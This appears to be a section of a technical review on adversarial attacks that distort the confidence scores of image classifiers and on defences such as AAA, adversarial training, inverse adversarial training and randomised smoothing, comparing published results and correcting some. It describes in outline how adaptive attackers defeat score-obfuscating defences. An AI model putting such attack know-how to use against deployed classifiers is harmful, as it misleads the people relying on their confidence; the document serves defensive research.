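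An attacker could easily anticipate the method. An attacker who wants errors accepted benefits from it, because it also raises the confidence of wrong answers. One who wants to lower confidence can search much as before, because a drop in the original confidence still causes a drop, though a smaller one, in the compressed confidence.

The published test probably didn't include an attacker who saw the compressed scores. The median search ended after 39 queries, about the same as without a defence. An underconfidence search stops at a near tie between classes, and it could not have reached one if every reported confidence had been at least 0.8. Obadinma and colleagues also tuned the defence to the attack they tested, by choosing the number of bins that gave the smallest error after the attack.

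### Misleading an attacker who queries the scores

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed AAA, a defence that misleads the black-box search. The search keeps a change to the input if it lowers the margin, measured here as the gap between the top two logits. AAA adjusts the logits so that the reported gap usually rises when the true gap falls.

The linear version of AAA divides the possible gaps into intervals, 6 wide by default, and reverses the order within each. A true gap of l between 0 and 6 is reported as 6 − l. An attacker who reduces the true gap from 5 to 4 sees the reported gap rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. The reported gap stays positive, so the predicted class doesn't change. AAA also tries to keep the confidence close to a temperature-scaled value, so that it remains useful to ordinary users.

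AAA worked well against ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%, while the same network with AAA kept 80.59%. AAA also lowered the network's ECE on clean images from 3.52% to 2.46%.

AAA was the second-best correction in the test of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, but the attack still raised ECE almost sixfold. With AAA, the ViT on Caltech-101 was already poorly calibrated before the attack, with an ECE of 0.189, and the attack raised it only to 0.196.

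An attacker with the weights can ignore the reported scores and compute gradients from the network without AAA. Chen and colleagues say AAA doesn't improve robustness to white-box attacks or stop attack images prepared on another model, because it hardly changes the boundaries between classes. AAA might still happen to defeat an attacker who ignored it, since it would aim to report a true gap of 0.1 as 5.9. But an attacker who knew the rule could stop at a true gap of 5.9 and let AAA reduce the reported gap to about 0.1. The term that protects confidence would work against this, so the resulting confidence would need measuring.

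### Tests with attackers who adapt

Chen and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the reversal. Searching in the opposite direction for 100 queries cut accuracy with linear AAA to 57.31%, compared with 81.36% under the ordinary attack. When the researchers replaced the straight lines with a sine curve, accuracy stayed at about 76% against the same adaptive attackers.

Fu and colleagues weakened the sine version too. Their attacker lowers the reported gap until progress stops, then raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. They also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a dead end. Here is the accuracy of one ImageNet network, RegNet-Y, on images it originally classified correctly:

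| Search | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square Attack | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Alternating direction | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Dashed Line Defense, their own method, makes the reported gap jump between two lines so that an attacker can't rely on whether the gap rises or falls. It had the best worst-case performance but can badly distort confidence. At their settings, it reports a true gap of 5.9 as about 0.03, which with two classes lowers confidence from 0.997 to 0.51 even without an attack.

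These tests measure whether the attacker changes the label, so they don't show how well the defenses protect confidence scores. Obadinma and colleagues report no adaptive test of either AAA or compression scaling. The alternating search would be easy to add to their attack, because it changes only the rule for keeping or discarding an image.

### A guaranteed lower limit

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. It averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image and calculates a lower bound on the average confidence that holds for any change to the image up to a given size. Obadinma and colleagues applied a version by Kumar and colleagues (2020) to 100 CIFAR-100 images, using 100,000 noisy samples for the estimates.

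The limits for attacked and original images weren't clearly different, although the error margins were very large. Accuracy suffered more. The smoothed classifier's average certified accuracy was 74% on the original images, 59% after the underconfidence attack and 76% after the overconfidence attack, while the ordinary network was right on about 88% of clean test images. A lower limit also doesn't stop an attacker from raising the confidence of a wrong answer.

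## Does training for robustness protect the confidence?

Adversarial training makes a classifier's confidence harder to move, but it usually leaves the classifier underconfident even without an attack. Attackers with a larger budget and knowledge of the true labels still left adversarially trained classifiers badly calibrated. Training on confidence attacks instead has given mixed results, and mathematical guarantees cover only very small changes to the input.

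Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each example. Adversarial training first perturbs the example to make the loss as high as possible within the budget, then adjusts the weights to reduce that higher loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \text{loss}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights. With cross-entropy as the loss, the inner attack lowers the probability of the true class. If the model's answer is right, this resembles an underconfidence attack that doesn't stop at the class boundary. If the answer is wrong, the inner attack tends to raise the probability of wrong classes, much like an overconfidence attack. But training never includes attacks that raise the confidence of right answers, because they would lower the loss.

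### The uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues asked whether this training also protects the confidence. They measure the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget, and call it the uncertainty span:

$$\text{span}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} H(f(x+\delta)) \;-\; \min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} H(f(x+\delta))$$

Real attacks may not reach the highest or lowest possible confidence, so the measured span is a lower limit on the true span. The spans are averaged over the test images to give the mean span. A second score averages the squared spans, which penalises large spans more heavily.

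A small span isn't enough to make a classifier useful, since a classifier that gives every class the same probability on every input has a span of zero.

### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

The theory covers two classes, A and B, with unlimited training data. Let z be the true probability that an input belongs to A, and a the probability the model gives to A. The standard training loss is lowest at a = z, so an ideal model would be perfectly calibrated.

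Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of the true class by b. If the label is A, the model gives it a − b, and if the label is B, the model gives it 1 − a − b. The average loss is

$$L = -z \log(a-b) - (1-z)\log(1-a-b)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{a-b} = \frac{1-z}{1-a-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = z - b\,(2z-1)$$

With z = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a is 0.82. The model's output has to stay below 0.9 because at 0.9 the attacker could push the probability of B down to zero, which would make the loss infinite on every example labelled B.

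The same result can be written as

$$a - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2b)\left(z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The attack therefore multiplies the model's distance from an even split by 1 − 2b, which raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.47 in this example. This is Ledda and colleagues' theorem that an adversarially trained model has at least as much entropy on clean inputs as a standard one.

The derivation works only if b is below one half, because otherwise the logarithms are undefined at the solution. The paper doesn't state this condition. The derivation also treats b as a constant while solving for a, although b depends on the weights that training adjusts.

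A more important simplification is that b is the same in both directions. Suppose instead that the attacker can lower the probability of A by $b_A$ on examples labelled A, and lower the probability of B by $b_B$ on examples labelled B. The same steps, which are not in the paper, give

$$a = z + b_A(1-z) - b_B\,z$$

If z is 0.9, $b_A$ is 0.3 and $b_B$ is 0.03, the best output is 0.903, so the trained model is slightly overconfident. Such a large imbalance between $b_A$ and $b_B$ isn't unreasonable for a confident prediction, because its confidence can fall much further than it can rise. The theorem is therefore better read as describing a tendency that has exceptions.

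### From higher entropy to robustness

The theorem is about clean inputs. Ledda and colleagues argue informally from there to robustness under attack, with separate arguments for the two directions.

For underconfidence, they note that with two classes, entropy is highest exactly on the class boundary. If adversarial training stops an attacker from reaching the boundary, it also stops the attacker from reaching maximum entropy. This is correct, but the attacker may still get arbitrarily close to maximum entropy. A prediction moved from 0.90 to 0.51 hasn't crossed the boundary, yet its entropy is almost at the maximum.

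For overconfidence attacks, they argue that a model with higher entropy must lose more of it to reach any given low value. But higher entropy also gives the attacker more room to reduce it, and the larger drop is harder to achieve only if the training also limits how fast the output can change. Earlier in the paper, they acknowledge that resistance to label changes doesn't guarantee resistance to overconfidence attacks.

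The two-class example makes it possible to compare the models under attack. Suppose an attacker can move the output of either model by 0.1:

| Training | Clean output | After underconfidence attack | After overconfidence attack | Entropy span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The adversarially trained model has the smaller entropy span, but only because entropy changes more slowly near an even split. The attacker shifts the predicted probability equally far in both models. The underconfidence attack leaves the adversarially trained model less certain than the standard one, and the overconfidence attack still raises its confidence above the true probability of 0.90. So if adversarial training protects the confidence, it must do so mainly by making b smaller, which has to be shown by experiment.

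### Tests on 23 robust classifiers

Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained classifiers. They attacked 8,000 test images from each dataset with 150 steps of projected gradient descent. The $L_\infty$ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, the same as in RobustBench.

One CIFAR-10 model, labelled C10, had by far the smallest mean span, 0.149, but this figure is marked as unreliable. The model's design hides useful gradients from the attacker, so a gradient attack may fail even if a damaging perturbation exists. The other CIFAR-10 models had mean spans from 0.335 to 0.920, or 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy for ten classes. The ImageNet models ranged from 1.348 to 2.272, or 20% to 33% of the maximum for 1,000 classes.

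The effect of an attack varies widely between images. In four of the CIFAR-10 models, the underconfidence attack left some images with an entropy of around 0.1 and pushed others to around 1.6. An attacker who can choose which images to alter can do more damage than the mean span suggests.

Here are six of the models. The signed error is accuracy minus confidence, so a positive value means underconfidence:

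| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Mean span | Signed error, clean | After underconfidence attack | After overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, C2 (ResNet-18) | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, C11 (WideResNet variant) | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, C1 (ResNet-50) | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
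| CIFAR-10, C14 (WideResNet) | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, I8 (ConvNeXt-L) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, I1 (ResNet-50) | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The paper's printed formula for the signed error has the opposite sign, confidence minus accuracy. The results can't have been calculated with that formula, because Model C2 would then have an average confidence of about 0.857 + 0.39, which is more than 1.

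The signed errors also show that adversarial training gave no special protection against overconfidence. On ImageNet, the overconfidence attack moved the signed error by 0.20 on average and the underconfidence attack by only 0.11. On CIFAR-10, excluding C10, both averages were about 0.1. The comparison isn't exact, because the underconfidence attack could change labels. If accuracy falls along with confidence, the signed error understates the drop in confidence.

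### What goes with a small span?

Ledda and colleagues report a slight correlation between resistance to ordinary attacks and resistance to attacks on uncertainty. Their tables support this. The rank correlation between a model's RobustBench rank and its rank by mean span is 0.44 for CIFAR-10 without C10, and 0.55 for ImageNet.

Clean underconfidence predicts the span better on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between the clean signed error and the mean span is −0.84, so the most underconfident models tend to have the smallest spans. On ImageNet the correlation is −0.57. The clearest case is C2, which has the smallest reliable span on CIFAR-10 but ranks near the bottom for resistance to ordinary attacks. It is right 86% of the time, with an average confidence of about 0.47.

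This suggests that part of the apparent robustness comes from models whose confidence is never very high. The correlations come from only 14 and 8 models, many with related designs, so they can't show how large that part is.

The study also ranks only adversarially trained models, with no standard model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training reduces their spans.

### Disguising unfamiliar images

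A system may use the entropy of its predictions to reject images that don't belong to any class it was trained on. Ledda and colleagues tested six adversarially trained WideResNets on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images mixed with 800 outliers. The outliers were either handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training data, or photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes, which look similar to it. The attacker lowered the entropy of the predictions on the outliers and did not change the CIFAR-10 images.

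AUROC here measures how well entropy separates outliers from familiar images:

| Model | New classes, clean | New classes, attacked | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| C5 | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
| C6 | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| C9 | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| C13 | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
| C14 | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

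The figures under attack are for a perturbation budget of 8/255. The paper's caption calls these underconfidence attacks, but raising the outliers' entropy would have made them easier to detect and so increased AUROC, which instead fell in every case.

Ledda and colleagues see robustness in these results because the scores don't collapse completely, whereas those of undefended models did in their earlier tests. That interpretation is fair for five of the six models. The exception is C14, which had the best score on new classes before the attack and ended well below the chance level of 0.5. It was also the CIFAR-10 model with the largest mean span.

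Five of the six models were only poor or moderate at separating digits from photographs, even without an attack. The researchers point out that entropy isn't designed to detect inputs far from the training data. Underconfidence probably makes this worse, since it gives familiar images high entropy, which makes them hard to tell from unfamiliar ones.

### A less favourable test

Obadinma and colleagues used a harsher test, their black-box maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100. They compared ordinary adversarial training with their own variant, calibration attack adversarial training, which trains only on label-preserving underconfidence and overconfidence examples. They also tested three WideResNets that led RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking. Here are two of those and the three ResNet-50 versions:

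| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50, calibration attack training | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| WideResNet by Gowal and colleagues | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.248 |
| WideResNet by Rebuffi and colleagues | 0.622 | 0.190 | 0.209 |

The third WideResNet, by Pang and colleagues, went from 0.185 to 0.214.

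Adversarial training reduced the attacked ResNet-50's ECE by less than a third and lowered its accuracy by nine points. It helped more on Caltech-101, where the attacked ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.079 with adversarial training and 0.397 without, and on traffic signs, where the figures were 0.160 and 0.419.

The attack-specific version did worse than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets, with 0.264 on Caltech-101 and 0.324 on traffic signs. This is surprising, since it trains on the kind of attack used in the test. One likely reason is that it trained on the white-box attacks, which did much less damage to an undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 than the black-box ones. Ordinary adversarial training may also be closer to the test than it looks, because its attack lowers the probability of the true class whether the model is right or wrong, and a maximum miscalibration attack does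 almost the same thing.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ledda and colleagues conclude that operators can rely on existing robust models and don't need a special defence. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that the RobustBench models are unsuitable for tasks that need calibrated confidence. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what they tested and measured.

The budgets were different. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 is about 12.8/255, or 1.6 times the 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 study. A model trained to resist small changes may fail against larger ones.

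The attacker's goals also differed. Ledda and colleagues moved every input's uncertainty in the same direction and averaged the signed errors. Their main score, the span, compares a model with itself and doesn't measure whether its confidence was accurate to begin with. A maximum miscalibration attack moves the confidence in right and wrong answers in opposite directions, and ECE counts errors of both signs.

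Underconfidence before the attack explains much of the rest. The WideResNets were already poorly calibrated, and the attack raised their ECE by only 0.02 to 0.11. They therefore look robust when judged by the change in ECE, but not by its final value.

The small rise in ECE doesn't prove that the model's confidence still helps tell right answers from wrong ones. A classifier with the Rebuffi model's accuracy of 0.622 that gave every answer a confidence of 0.413 would also have an ECE of 0.209, the value measured after the attack, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. The published results don't include AUROC or the risk-coverage curve, so they can't rule out that the attacked model's confidence is equally uninformative.

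An operator could correct the underconfidence after training with a temperature below 1, but this would also magnify the attacker's effect on the logits. In the two-class example, a temperature of 0.69 raises the clean output from 0.82 back to 0.90. The attacker's range then moves from 0.72–0.92 to about 0.80–0.97, and the entropy span grows from 0.31 to 0.38. The span is still below the standard model's 0.50, so the correction would give up only part of the benefit of adversarial training. Neither study tests this correction on adversarially trained models.

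### Training against a range of attackers

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, train on a random distribution of attacks in place of a single worst case. Their networks are Bayesian, so each prediction averages over many possible settings of the weights. For each training image, the method draws a possible attacked version and raises the probability of the correct label on it. Several versions of the method differ in where the attacks come from:

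- OS50 uses one gradient step plus random noise.
- MIX combines several types of attack.
- NN50 uses a second neural network that learns to generate attacks.

OS50 and NN50 train on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Arce and colleagues tested all of them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an $L_2$ budget of 2. One of the attacks maximised entropy and was free to change the label. They measured accuracy and negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the true class, so lower is better:

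| Model | Accuracy: clean, entropy attack | Negative log-likelihood: clean, entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.96, 0.89 | 0.12, 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87, 0.79 | 2.82, 3.24 |
| OS50 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.37, 0.81 |
| MIX | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.22, 0.43 |
| NN50 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.38, 0.81 |

The entropy attack reduced accuracy as much in the adversarially trained model as in the undefended one, so adversarial training gave no protection here. But the adversarial training was weak. It used single-step attacks, and an ordinary 50-step attack cut the model's accuracy to 0.14. The result is therefore weak evidence about the much stronger models on RobustBench.

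The adversarially trained model's clean score of 2.82 is worse than the 2.30 (log 10) it would get by giving all ten digits the same probability. To score that badly while being right 87% of the time, it must have given the true class almost no probability on many of its mistakes. It was therefore badly overconfident on its errors. The theorem predicts higher entropy, but real training on limited data doesn't have to reach the theoretical optimum.

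MIX did best among the defended models under the entropy attack, but its training included a combined attack that raises entropy in half its steps. OS50 was not trained on such an attack and lost equally little accuracy, although its log-likelihood worsened more.

Arce and colleagues also tested selective classification on an equal mixture of digits and pictures of clothing. The attacker raised the predictive entropy on the digits while trying to change their labels, and lowered it on the clothing. The system then discarded the more uncertain half of the images. At every attack strength, MIX and NN50 were more accurate on the remaining half than the models that tried to reconstruct the clean image at test time.

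### Training on underconfident examples

Cheng and colleagues use their smooth underconfidence loss to generate training examples, a method they call inverse adversarial training. At each training step, the attack searches for a version of the image that the model still classifies correctly but with low confidence. The model then learns to assign the true class a high probability for that version.

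The tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attack budgets from 0.02 to 0.1. Ordinary adversarial training gave some protection against the underconfidence attack, but inverse adversarial training resisted it better. Combining the two worked about as well as inverse training alone, and better at budgets below 0.08. The combination also matched the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training under standard attacks.

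Two older defences made the underconfidence problem worse. One of them, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (Stutz et al., 2020), teaches a model to give low confidence on perturbed inputs so that the system can reject them. This helps against an attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted, but it makes it easier for an attacker to get right answers rejected by perturbing the inputs.

There is still little evidence for the combined method. The paper shows its defence results only as curves, and two tables meant to compare the method with the underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues are empty. The paper also uses "overconfidence attack" for an ordinary attack that makes the model confidently wrong. It doesn't test attacks that raise confidence without changing the predicted class, so it can't show that the method protects against both overconfidence and underconfidence attacks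 as this report defines them.

### Uncertainty in vision-language classifiers

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes, so it can handle classes it has no labelled examples of. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that ordinary attacks often make CLIP's predictions both wrong and more certain. On CIFAR-10, this happened with a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

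Their defence treats CLIP's scores as amounts of evidence. If $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the description of class k, on a scale from −1 to 1, the evidence for that class is

$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{s_k + 1}{0.07}\right)$$

Each class's share of the evidence gives its probability, and the total evidence separately measures how much support the model has for any answer. Softmax probabilities do not preserve this total. If every similarity falls by 0.07, the probabilities stay the same, but the total evidence falls by a factor of e, about 2.7.

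During fine-tuning, the method makes the full distribution of evidence for an attacked image match the one for the clean image. Earlier methods mostly pulled the attacked image towards the description of the correct class, which could distort the image's relation to similar classes. Lu and colleagues tested the method on 16 single-label datasets and one multi-label dataset. They report better calibrated uncertainty under attack, with competitive accuracy.

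This addresses a side effect of ordinary attacks. The attackers in the CIFAR-10 comparison wanted to change the class, and uncertainty fell as a result. An attack aimed directly at the evidence could have quite different effects. The paper also assumes that uncertainty should rise as inputs get harder. This has the same drawback as confidence-calibrated training when an attacker wants correct answers to be rejected.

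### Certified limits on confidence

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues applied to confidence, instead limits how much any attack of a given size can change the average confidence over noisy copies of an image.

The simplest limits of this kind use Gaussian noise. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average probability of a class over the noisy copies, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. After any change to the image with an $L_2$ size of at most r, the new average stays between

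$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The lower limit constrains underconfidence attacks, and the upper limit constrains overconfidence attacks. With an average confidence of 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the limits are 0.61 and 0.99 for a radius of 0.25. Doubling the radius to 0.5 reduces the lower limit to 0.24.

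These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a radius of 0.25 corresponds to changing each of them by a little over 1/255. Changing each value by 8/255 has an $L_2$ size of 1.74. At that radius, the limits in this example are practically 0 and 1, so they guarantee almost nothing.

More noise would extend the radius but make the images harder to recognise. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is slower than the original network and, as the earlier test showed, less accurate. Because the average comes from sampling, the limits hold with high probability rather than certainty.

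A calibration guarantee must cover a whole set of predictions. According to Obadinma and colleagues, Emde and colleagues (2023) extended the approach by calculating worst-case bounds on the calibration error.

A simple bound shows how this can work. Suppose that each prediction i has certified limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ on its confidence and that the attack preserves the labels. The gap between confidence and outcome is then at most $1 - l_i$ for a right answer and $u_i$ for a wrong one. ECE can never exceed the average gap over individual predictions, because averaging within bins can only cancel errors. Therefore

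$$\text{ECE} \leq \frac{1}{n}\left( \sum_{\text{right}} (1 - l_i) + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i \right)$$

If a model gives 900 right answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 wrong ones with a confidence of 0.6, its ECE is 0.15. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, the certificate guarantees that confidence stays at or above 0.61 on the right answers and at or below 0.895 on the wrong ones. No label-preserving attack of that size can therefore raise ECE above 0.44. Without the certificate, the limit for a ten-class model with this accuracy would be 0.91.
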